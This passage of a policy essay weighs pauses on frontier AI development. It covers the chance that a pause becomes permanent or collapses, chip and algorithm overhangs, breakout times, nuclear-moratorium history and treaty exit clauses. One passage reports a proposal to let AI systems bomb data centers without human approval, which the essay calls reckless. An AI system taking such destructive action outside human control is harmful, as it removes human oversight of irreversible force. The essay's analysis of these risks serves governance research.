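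Barnett cites past moratoria to show that both outcomes are possible. Governments or scientists soon lifted some, including those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, while others became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and on editing inherited genes. Barnett also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in the second group, but it broke down in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. Researchers who wanted to resume their work pushed to lift the temporary moratoria in biology. Human cloning has few such supporters, and many people object to it on moral grounds that better safety data wouldn't address. AI has powerful supporters and a growing number of moral opponents, so the historical cases don't clearly favor either outcome.

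Barnett also thinks a very long pause would be extremely hard to enforce. He compares AI to tax havens, which persist because some country always profits from being one. Suppose a ban on making chips raised the price of computing to 11 times its earlier level. If prices still halved every two to three years, they would return to that level in about seven to ten years. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. If hardware and algorithms both kept improving at those rates, the ban would lose its effect in about two years.

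The enforcers would therefore have to control research and ever smaller amounts of computing power, and Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak similarly objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Supporters of a pause answer that controlling large data centers is currently no harder than controlling nuclear material. That is plausible for the first few years of a pause, but Barnett's calculation concerns later years.

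An AI pause is less likely than the whaling moratorium to become permanent through neglect, because the moratorium continues if nobody acts, while an AI pause would take more effort every year to keep effective. Barnett fears both that a pause will last and that it can't last without extreme measures. These fears are compatible only if governments are willing to take those measures. If they aren't, a pause would probably stop working even if it remained legally in force.

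In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a society which stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, though she admits she may be missing something. She compares the worry to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence would be so wonderful, people are unlikely to forget about it. On this view, those who insist on going ahead now are accepting huge downsides to keep the decision away from future people who could make it just as well.

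This reply leaves out that voting rules can let a minority keep a pause in place, as they did with whaling. Nobody forgot about whaling, and the moratorium survived even after a majority declared it unnecessary. Still, Grace has the better argument about very long periods. A voting rule could block superintelligence for centuries only if every generation left it alone, even though each could replace the treaty or withdraw from it. Grace and Barnett may not disagree much about the facts, because Barnett would call a 15-year pause indefinite and Grace would hardly consider it extremely long. Barnett doesn't find a truly permanent pause particularly plausible either.

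The risk also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom considers it lowest when the leading developer stops voluntarily and uses up its lead, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it came from a mass political movement that had stigmatized superintelligence rather than from officials solving a practical problem. The risk is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom sees less danger in an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period.

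A ban is hardest to evade when it covers every country, but that coverage also makes it hardest to escape if it turns out to be a mistake.

### What a permanent halt would cost

People who agree about all these probabilities can still disagree about whether to risk a permanent halt. Bostrom's paper looks at the decision only from the standpoint of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people more expected years than never launching whenever

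(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

To see how much this depends on the assumptions, let *h* be the value of a permanent halt as a fraction of the value of a successful launch, with extinction valued at zero. Launching is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 1 − *h*. In Bostrom's example, *h* is 40/1,400, or about 3%. The table shows other possibilities. The first two rows use figures from the paper, the third applies the paper's method of discounting to the same choice, and the last is an illustration.

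| Assumption | Value of a permanent halt (*h*) | Risk below which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings 1,400 years of life | 3% | 97% |
| Success brings only 60 years of life | 67% | 33% |
| Success brings 1,400 years, but people discount future years at 3% a year | 56% | 44% |
| Human life without superintelligence is nearly as good as life with it | 90% | 10% |

The famous 97% therefore comes mostly from counting a year of life in the 33rd century as much as next year. With an ordinary discount rate, the same model rejects an immediate launch at a 50% risk if the only alternative is never to launch. (If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises again, to 72%.)

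Never launching is a poor baseline, however, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long to wait. Safety research can reduce the risk during a wait, but people die in the meantime. In the basic model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save more expected life than would be lost to ordinary deaths that year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is shorter when safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because little waiting is needed.

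Bostrom's main result assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence to study. It is then usually best to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at the self-improvement threshold could fit this result if the threshold comes late enough and the pause lasts months or years rather than several decades.

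The result depends on how fast safety research improves, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months and then at 25% a year for another year, which roughly halves it. In one scenario where the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch under the model is the end of that period, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 26%. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the framework. Bostrom doesn't derive a policy from it, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

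The difference between a long pause and a permanent one matters more when future generations are counted. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 78% of the people now alive would die during a 60-year pause, so for them it would be no better than a permanent halt. For someone who cares mainly about the thousands of generations that could follow, a 60-year delay matters very little. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on such a view, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. But the same person might consider a permanent halt nearly as bad as extinction if most of what those generations could achieve depends on superintelligence.

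Such a person has to weigh the risk that the pause removes against the risk that it never ends. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a pause, *q* the chance of extinction if developers launch after a successful pause, and *e* the chance that the pause is permanent. Ignoring the cost of the delay itself, pausing is better if

*e* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q* − *h*)

provided that a launch after the pause would be better than a permanent halt. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of permanence for some illustrative numbers.

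| How much the pause reduces the risk | If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction (*h* = 0) | If a permanent halt is half as good as success (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | 4% | 8% |
| From 20% to 5% | 16% | 33% |
| From 50% to 10% | 44% | Any |

If Grace is right that a permanent pause is unlikely, pausing passes in every row. If the chance of a permanent pause were as high as 20%, someone who put the risk from AI at 20% would have to decide whether a world without superintelligence is worth living in for the long run. That decision depends on values, so no test of an AI system can settle it.

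Other dangers complicate the estimate of *h*. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is the largest part of it, and to increase it if the other risks are larger. After a permanent halt, humanity would face those risks indefinitely without a superintelligence's help, but also without the AI systems that could make some of them worse.

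At the other extreme, some people think that launching a superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They consider even a permanent halt better than going ahead, and an indefinite one the obvious policy until somebody solves the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose a treaty of unlimited duration on these grounds, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. One of Barnett's critics takes a similar view and wants to permanently restrict only systems that aren't rigorously shown to be safe. If that works, only the dangerous part of the technology stays banned, which Plan A also allows.

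Lifland, whose position is less extreme, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. But if the Chinese government were determined to race whatever the United States offered, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. A pause on these terms could end before alignment is solved, so it is unlikely to become permanent by accident.

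Another argument for pausing is that people can still end a pause that has lasted too long, unless a government has become powerful enough to stop them, but nobody can reverse extinction. This matters a lot to anyone who cares about the distant future. It matters much less to a 70-year-old with heart disease, who might have lived for centuries without the pause and will die before a later generation ends it.

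## The risk that a pause collapses suddenly

A pause can also fail by ending before anyone has met its conditions. The nuclear deal that Iran made with six world powers in 2015 began to collapse this way. International inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. The United States still withdrew in May 2018, under a new president who disliked the deal, although nobody claimed that the danger of an Iranian bomb had passed.

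### What could bring a pause down

A change of government is probably the hardest cause of a collapse to guard against. A ten-year pause would span at least two US presidential elections, and each new president would inherit its drawbacks without having chosen it. A government that stays in office may also change its mind, for example because its economy is doing badly or because it has used the pause to catch up and now expects to win a race.

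Suspected cheating can end an agreement as easily as real cheating. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues warn that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Inspections would help, but they would also produce false alarms. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors catch 90% of cheats but wrongly suspect an honest country 5% of the time. Slightly more than half of their alarms would then be false. An accused government would deny cheating whether or not it was guilty, and its rival might feel unable to wait for proof. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a government that fears a secret project elsewhere is tempted to start its own first.

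A country outside the agreement could also catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without making everyone else stop, the next-closest developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years.

Even a minor dispute could escalate if the agreement has no procedure for settling it. One critic makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The plan has a lot of detail on how each government could see and destroy the other's data centers, but almost none on how they would decide which uses to allow.

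### How an overhang builds up

If governments halt the training of stronger models but put no limit on chips, factories will keep making chips and AI companies will keep buying them to run existing models for customers. The same chips can usually train models too. When the halt ends, developers will have many more chips than when it began, and they can switch them to training, perhaps within days.

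The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through a two-year pause, the computing power sold each quarter would be about 6.25 times (2.5²) as large by the end. The total computing power of the stock of AI chips would grow by about the same factor.

Slower sales growth would help less than one might expect, because at this growth rate the existing stock equals only about 13 months of current sales. Even if sales stopped growing on the first day of the halt, companies would add another 24 months' worth, and the stock would nearly triple.

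More chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI self-improvement. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make one about five times as fast. The last column of the table applies that estimate to an explosion that would have taken one year if it had started before the halt.

| Chip sales during a two-year halt | Quarterly sales at the end | Stock of chips at the end | Length of the explosion |
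|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 6.25 times as large | 6.25 times as large | 3.3 months |
| Stay at the starting level | Unchanged | 2.8 times as large | 5.8 months |
| Fall by half at once | Half as large | 1.9 times as large | 7.6 months |
| Stop | None | Unchanged | 12 months |

These figures don't account for chips wearing out, and they assume AI research gets the same share of the chips after the halt as before.

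The first row may be too high. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though these could reflect a lull between generations of chips. A halt could also reduce demand directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. If it had to stop the research, it could handle more than four times as much customer use without buying another chip. Even if customer use grew 2.5-fold a year, the spare chips would last about 19 months. The split is only an illustration, but it suggests that a company like this would have little reason to buy chips for most of a two-year halt. Investors might also lose interest.

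However, demand might not fall, because a company or government that expected the pause to end on a known date might keep buying chips to be ready. A cap on chip production would be more dependable, but the table shows that freezing production at today's level would still leave enough of an overhang to halve the length of the explosion. To prevent a hardware overhang altogether, governments would have to let factories make only enough chips to replace those that fail.

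### Ideas that accumulate

Research ideas are harder to limit than chips, because nobody can count them or lock them up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, each chip could do the work of nine. Combined with the 6.25-fold growth in hardware, this would give developers the equivalent of 56 times their original computing power when the pause ended.

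The halt would probably slow this research too, since new algorithms must be tested on large models. One participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a halt stopped all of that, the remaining progress would make chips only about 25% more productive over two years. Nobody knows where the actual gain would fall between 25% and ninefold. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold gain by itself, and a similar discovery might come without warning during a pause.

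The MIRI draft treaty would prohibit some research outright. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Plan A instead makes companies publish their algorithms, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

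### Why a sudden end could be worse than no pause

In a planned exit, regulators can release chips and methods gradually and test the resulting models before releasing more. If the agreement collapses, every developer gets access to all of them at once, and each knows that its rivals have it too. A company that stops for a few weeks to test its models may lose the race.

Plan A would make such a race much faster by building more chips while holding back algorithms. It does this because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas, and developers with plenty of computing power can use less efficient models whose reasoning people can read. But Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than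 a day if it failed in 2040. The 2040 figure is hard to believe, since it extends a rough rule across a 10,000-fold increase and something else would probably become a bottleneck first. But even two weeks is less time than most governments need to agree on a response.

More companies and countries would also be able to join a race by then, and their relative strength would have changed. In Forethought's figures, the US share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Forethought worries that China would be much better placed to win a race after a collapse than it is today.

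Whether a pause is worth these risks depends on how likely a good outcome is without one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown and 95% with a ten-year slowdown that goes as planned. On those numbers, a slowdown with a 50% chance of collapsing would be worth trying even if every collapse ended in disaster, because the chance of a great future would still be 47.5%.

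Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe without a pause is only 10% should be much more careful about pausing. If a completed pause would reduce that risk to 2%, but half of all pauses collapse, then pausing increases the overall risk whenever the risk after a collapse is above 18%. A race with six times as many chips could plausibly be that dangerous.

### How long an agreement could last

Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons why Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. First, agreements fall apart; the START treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran deal barely two years. Second, each side could have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which the forecasters think could produce a dangerous military AI after somewhat more than a decade. Third, better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on the kind of hardware a university owns, and no inspector could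 find all of it. Fourth, as McAleese points out, a delay leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer.

Another of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, which would give a two-year pause an 87% chance of surviving and a 30-year halt about 13%. The yearly risk might fall once governments got used to the agreement, or rise as the original leaders left office, so the 30-year figure is very uncertain.

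The hidden chips are harder to assess. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a smaller figure than Astral Codex Ten, a median of 0.5% of the world's computing power for a competently run Chinese project. But the speed of algorithmic progress matters more than which figure is right. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, it would take under four years for 1.5% of today's chips to be able to do what all of them can do now, and under five years for 0.5%. For 1.5% to take ten years, algorithms would have to improve no faster than about 1.5-fold a year. This is only a rough check on the forecasters' model, but it suggests that their ten-year estimate depends on the agreement slowing research down a lot, and on secret projects not getting hold of better methods.

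The same trend would make inspectors' job harder under the MIRI draft, which lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips in unmonitored places. After five years of threefold annual gains, 16 chips could do what nearly 3,900 can do today.

Scher and colleagues accept most of these dangers and still want an agreement that could last for decades. They acknowledge that it might fail because of outsiders or a secret state project, and that leaders might have to choose between accepting the risk of such a project and ending the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves. They treat the short life of agreements as a reason to strengthen this one with research bans, export controls and enforcement against outsiders, rather than as a reason to hurry. A plan to finish alignment work in 15 years would fail if the work takes 30, even if the agreement holds.

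Governments could also make an agreement last longer by reducing the hardware available for a race. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips. This is physically feasible because few firms are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

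Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to stop it. They still chose to let existing chips stay in use so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. Dismantling would protect best against a sudden race, but governments would have to do the most at the start, and a few thousand hidden chips would matter more if nobody else had any. Krueger adds that dismantling becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because more chips are in circulation and the models that run on them are more capable.

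### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty to ban tests. The pause rested only on separate public statements, with no inspectors and no notice period. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year at a time. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would announce it before doing so. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

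France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, which wrecked a summit, and by the summer of 1961 the two sides were in a dangerous confrontation over Berlin. In July, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. Soviet diplomats meanwhile kept negotiating in Geneva. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the tension over Germany. It set off the first bomb of the new series about two days later, on September 1.

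More than 50 Soviet tests followed in just over two months. One, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest human-made explosion. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a major series above ground. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year.

The moratorium still lowered the average number of tests. The United States and the Soviet Union together averaged about 80 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, and about 61 a year from 1959 to 1962, because they held none in 1959 and 1960. But the outcome was much worse in terms of explosive power, since the tests of 1961 and 1962 account for more than half of the power ever released by nuclear tests above ground. The moratorium was not the only cause of the surge in testing, since Khrushchev also wanted a show of strength over Berlin.

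Nobody had proved that either side was cheating when the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961. The Soviet Union gained an advantage from preparations that the moratorium didn't forbid, and an AI company could similarly have its data, code and chips ready for when a pause ended. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests above ground, which each could detect with its own instruments, but still allowed underground tests.

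After their moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union had a second chance to negotiate because the rush of tests, though alarming, didn't settle the contest between them. Testing one bomb also didn't greatly speed up development of the next. At the self-improvement threshold, each AI advance could speed up the next, so if a pause collapsed, the race might be over before anyone could negotiate a better agreement.

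### Making the exit less sudden

A notice period helps only against governments that leave openly. The Soviet Union could have kept preparing during one, and a government hiding a training run would not give notice. Finke's four-month notice period would also be longer than the explosion in the first row of the table above, so the other parties would have to do most of what they planned in response before the notice ran out. Inspectors would therefore need full access until the last day.

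Negotiators could instead set the limits according to how long a cheater would need. The Iran deal, for example, was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. One proposal would apply the idea to AI and aim for two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that three years might turn out to be one.

Let *W* be the computing work needed, with today's algorithms, to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Let *C* be the work a country could do in a year with the chips it could seize or divert, and *A* the factor by which algorithms have improved since then. The breakout time in years is

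*T* = *W* / (*C* × *A*)

If *T* is three years now and algorithms become three times as efficient, *T* falls to one year. To restore it, governments would have to take away two-thirds of the chips or move the permitted level further from the dangerous one. Under the proposal, this could mean destroying the weights of some existing models. *T* is the right quantity to control, but nobody knows how to measure *W*, and near the self-improvement threshold the permitted models would themselves speed up the work.

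A breakout rule can't keep governments in an agreement, as Iran shows. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. In early 2023 an American official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. The rule did give other governments several years to react.

Forethought would first have governments stop building new data centers and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centers they had already built. This is a good argument, but the plan is less reversible than it looks, because nobody can take back an algorithm that researchers already know. Better algorithms also help secret projects more than guarded chips do, and they may produce models whose reasoning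 people can't read.

The AI Futures Project relies on mutual destruction of data centers to remove the overhang if Plan A fails. Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to choose between racing and destroying the data centers on both sides. Destroying them would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. To stop either country from rebuilding quickly, the attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would be reckless if false alarms were as common as in the earlier example.

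An agreement could also specify what happens if it fails. Under Plan A, each country would have an agreed stock of chips in "cold storage" that survives the destruction. This stock would be smaller than what the country had during the deal and roughly proportional to the balance of power beforehand, so a race would start from a lower level.

A milder version would replace the pause with a limit on research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that no company devote more than 15% of its computing power to making models more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. Such a cap could take effect automatically when a pause collapsed, but a percentage would be the wrong measure after a long halt, because companies could have many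 more chips by then. If a company's stock of chips had grown 6.25-fold, 15% of the new stock would equal 94% of the old one, and the company in their example would be doing more research than before the pause. The cap would have to be about 10% to hold the company to its earlier amount of research, and lower than that to slow it down. Drafters should therefore set the limit as a fixed amount of computing power.

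Any slow restart requires governments to follow a rule just after their agreement has failed. They are more likely to follow it if each can see that the others are doing the same, so inspections should be set up under a separate treaty that stays in force when the pause ends. Without inspections, each country will choose its speed based on what it fears the others are doing. Lifland's fallback, in which the United States resumes as slowly as it can without losing to China, would be slow only if American officials knew how fast China was going.

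A company that pauses alone can announce in advance what would make it resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. Rivals would know from the start that the pause might be short, so its end would be less of a shock. But Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were following.

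## How doubt about the exit affects willingness to agree to a pause

A government has to decide whether to join a pause before it knows how the pause will end. It may refuse because it thinks the pause will never end, or because it thinks the pause will end too soon or with a rival in the lead. Finke notes that some people see the lack of consensus about the exit as a barrier to an agreement. These doubts are hard to relieve at the same time, because a clause that reassures one government, such as an expiry date, may worry another.

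### A break-even calculation

Let safe advanced AI be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose a government values continuing without a pause at 0.80, a pause that ends well at 0.92 and a permanent halt at 0.10. (The numbers are only illustrations.) If *e* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and it otherwise ends well, agreeing is worthwhile when

0.92 × (1 − *e*) + 0.10 × *e* > 0.80

The government would accept the pause if *e*, the chance that the pause becomes permanent, is below 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. The limit is low because the government gains only 0.12 if the pause works and loses 0.70 if it becomes permanent. A government that values a permanent halt at 0.50 would lose only 0.30, so it would accept a chance of up to about 29%.

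Now add a chance *c* that the pause collapses suddenly, which leaves a race with more chips and less trust than before. If the government values that outcome at 0.70, agreeing is worthwhile when

0.82*e* + 0.22*c* < 0.12

The table gives the highest chance of permanence that the government would accept.

| Chance of sudden collapse | If a permanent halt is worth 0.10 | If a permanent halt is worth 0.50 |
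|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 55% or more | No pause is worthwhile | No pause is worthwhile |

At a 50% chance of collapse, almost any doubt about permanence is a reason to refuse a pause. Supporters of Plan A can accept such odds because they value continuing at far less than 0.80.

The limits also differ between countries, because a collapse would hurt some more than others. Suppose the leading country would lose its lead in a collapse and values that outcome at 0.60, while the country behind it would have caught up by then and values it at 0.78. If both put the chance of collapse at 30%, the leader will accept only a 3% chance of a permanent pause, but the follower will accept almost 10%.

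People disagree about an expiry date because they value a permanent halt and a collapse differently. The government in the first column rates a permanent halt 0.82 below a pause that ends well, and a collapse 0.22 below it. It would therefore accept an expiry date that made a permanent halt five percentage points less likely, even if the date made a collapse 18 points more likely. Someone who values a permanent halt at 0.50 and a collapse at 0.40 would reject the same date if it made a collapse more than four points more likely.

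A vague exit clause can prevent agreement even if governments aren't too pessimistic on average. Suppose half of them put the chance that the pause becomes permanent at 3%, and the other half put it at 23%. The average is 13%, below the 15% limit, but the second half would still refuse. If two governments were picked at random and both had to sign, the chance of agreement would be about one in four.

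### Why longer agreements are harder to reach

Political scientists have studied how the terms of a treaty affect whether states sign it. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that could both gain from cooperating but prefer different versions of the deal. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they settle, each has a short-run incentive to cheat, but the threat that the other will stop cooperating deters cheating.

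Suppose they divide a yearly benefit of 1. Let *d* be the difference between the two versions of the deal, *k*₁ and *k*₂ what each state loses every year without a deal, and *r* the rate at which both discount the future. If they don't settle immediately, the expected delay in years is

*t* = *d* / [*r* × (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂ − *d*)]

In one of Fearon's examples, *d* is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future at 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, but it would be five years at a discount rate of 2%. States that care more about the future have more to gain from the better version of the deal and lose less by waiting for it. Fearon finds the same effect when the deal lasts longer, since states are bound by its terms for more years.

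The model predicts that governments could agree on a six-month halt much faster than on a pause meant to last for decades. They would probably bargain hardest over terms they couldn't revisit, such as how many chips each country would have when development resumed. Shared fear would shorten the delay, though. If each state lost 50 a year without a deal instead of 5, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate would fall from a year to about five weeks.

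Fearon also expects states not to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce. They might still sign something vague for political reasons, so signatures on a general statement about pausing would be weak evidence of willingness to pause. A long dispute over the resumption conditions, however, would suggest that both sides expected the agreement to hold.

Deadlines can end such fights if the parties believe the deadlines will hold. Fearon found that the deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves had been largely useless. But in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, states made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Finke's five-year deadline for agreeing on resumption conditions looks more like the ones trade negotiators set for themselves, because the parties could extend it by two years.

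In the model, a cheater gains only until the other state notices, and then both suffer from the loss of cooperation. But a country that secretly reached superintelligence during a pause might never be punished. Delay is also more dangerous for AI than for trade, because AI systems keep improving while the negotiators hold out. A year of bargaining over better exit terms could use up much of the time the pause was supposed to gain.

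### Letting a party out temporarily

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, offer a partial answer to Fearon. They study escape clauses, which let a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking or ending the agreement. In their model, two governments first negotiate the penalty for using the clause and then set their trade barriers each year. Neither knows how much pressure its own industries will put on it in future years. When the pressure is unusually high, a government can protect an industry for a while, pay the penalty and then return to the agreement.

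The penalty for using an escape clause has to be moderate. If it is too low, governments use the clause all the time and little cooperation remains. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement instead. With a well-chosen penalty, an escape clause makes the initial agreement easier to reach, because governments don't have to keep to the original terms in every situation. Rosendorff and Milner think expiry dates and planned renegotiations can also provide flexibility, but less efficiently.

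A pause agreement could let a government exceed the compute cap for a few months during a recession or a military scare, perhaps in exchange for handing over some of its chips or accepting more inspections. Governments that feared a permanent pause would then have less reason to refuse the agreement.

However, an escape clause depends on the country being able to return to the agreement's terms. A government that raises a tariff can lower it again and keep little lasting advantage. If it trains a stronger model during a three-month escape from a pause, it keeps both the model and what its researchers learned. Parties to a trade agreement tolerate an escape because they may want to use the clause themselves later, but using it later may not help them once a rival's self-improvement loop has started.

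An effective penalty for using an escape clause may also be impossible to set. Near the self-improvement threshold, a few months without limits might be worth more to a government than everything it gains from the agreement. Any penalty large enough to deter that government would then be too large for it to accept voluntarily. An escape clause could still cover restrictions whose effects governments can reverse, such as a limit on how many chips may run permitted models for customers, but it shouldn't cover training.

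### Letting a party leave

Most treaties also offer a permanent way out. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A state that can leave if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join, and it may accept deeper commitments. But its partners have less reason to invest in complying if they expect it to leave. If drafters make the exit too hard, states may refuse to sign or may break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome.

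In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau examined how common exit clauses are in a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Departing states most often had to give six or 12 months' notice, and some couldn't leave until the treaty had been in force for a set number of years. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos finds systematic patterns in notice periods and in the time before a state can use the clause, and argues that drafters design such details to prevent opportunism.

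The Paris climate agreement shows how much the details of an exit clause can matter. It barred states from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined under his successor 107 days later. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so he had to give only the year's notice.

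A similar bar on leaving early would reassure a government worried about the next American president. But it would also make the pause less attractive to that president's party, whose votes might be needed for ratification. Nobody knows much about how governments weigh these effects. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* notes that even for environmental treaties, little is known about how notice periods affect states' decisions to join.

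The argument that an option to leave serves as insurance is weaker for AI. If a leading AI developer leaves a pause, the others may have to join a race that could kill everyone, whereas a country that leaves a fishing agreement only reduces the others' catch. One country's option to leave therefore makes a pause riskier for its partners. That option also doesn't protect a country if another launches a superintelligence too early, which would be irreversible.

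### The case that a pause would help the wrong side

Amodei gave three reasons in November for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states bears most directly on how a pause would end, but his confidence in safety may influence the conclusion more. In the break-even example without a collapse, raising the value of continuing from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the acceptable chance of a permanent pause from 15% to about 2%. Lowering the value to 0.60 raises the acceptable chance to 39%.

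Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He thus concedes that a pause could be the right choice, but he doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind or what would later let Anthropic resume.

Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. It doesn't think a domestic slowdown would be enough, because the American lead is far shorter than the many years it thinks are needed.

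Pausing first is a credible signal because a government that wanted only to slow its rival would be unlikely to give up months of its own progress. If the United States paused first, that might also persuade Chinese officials who suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

Stopping first as a signal also weakens the American bargaining position. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less without a deal can hold out longer and usually gets the terms it prefers. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If the United States stopped and China continued, each month of talks would use up part of that lead, and China would have a reason to prolong them. The AI Futures Project's plan to resume if China insists on racing would limit the damage, but only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would resume. Announcing a date for reviewing the pause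 would make that threat more believable but slightly weaken the original signal.

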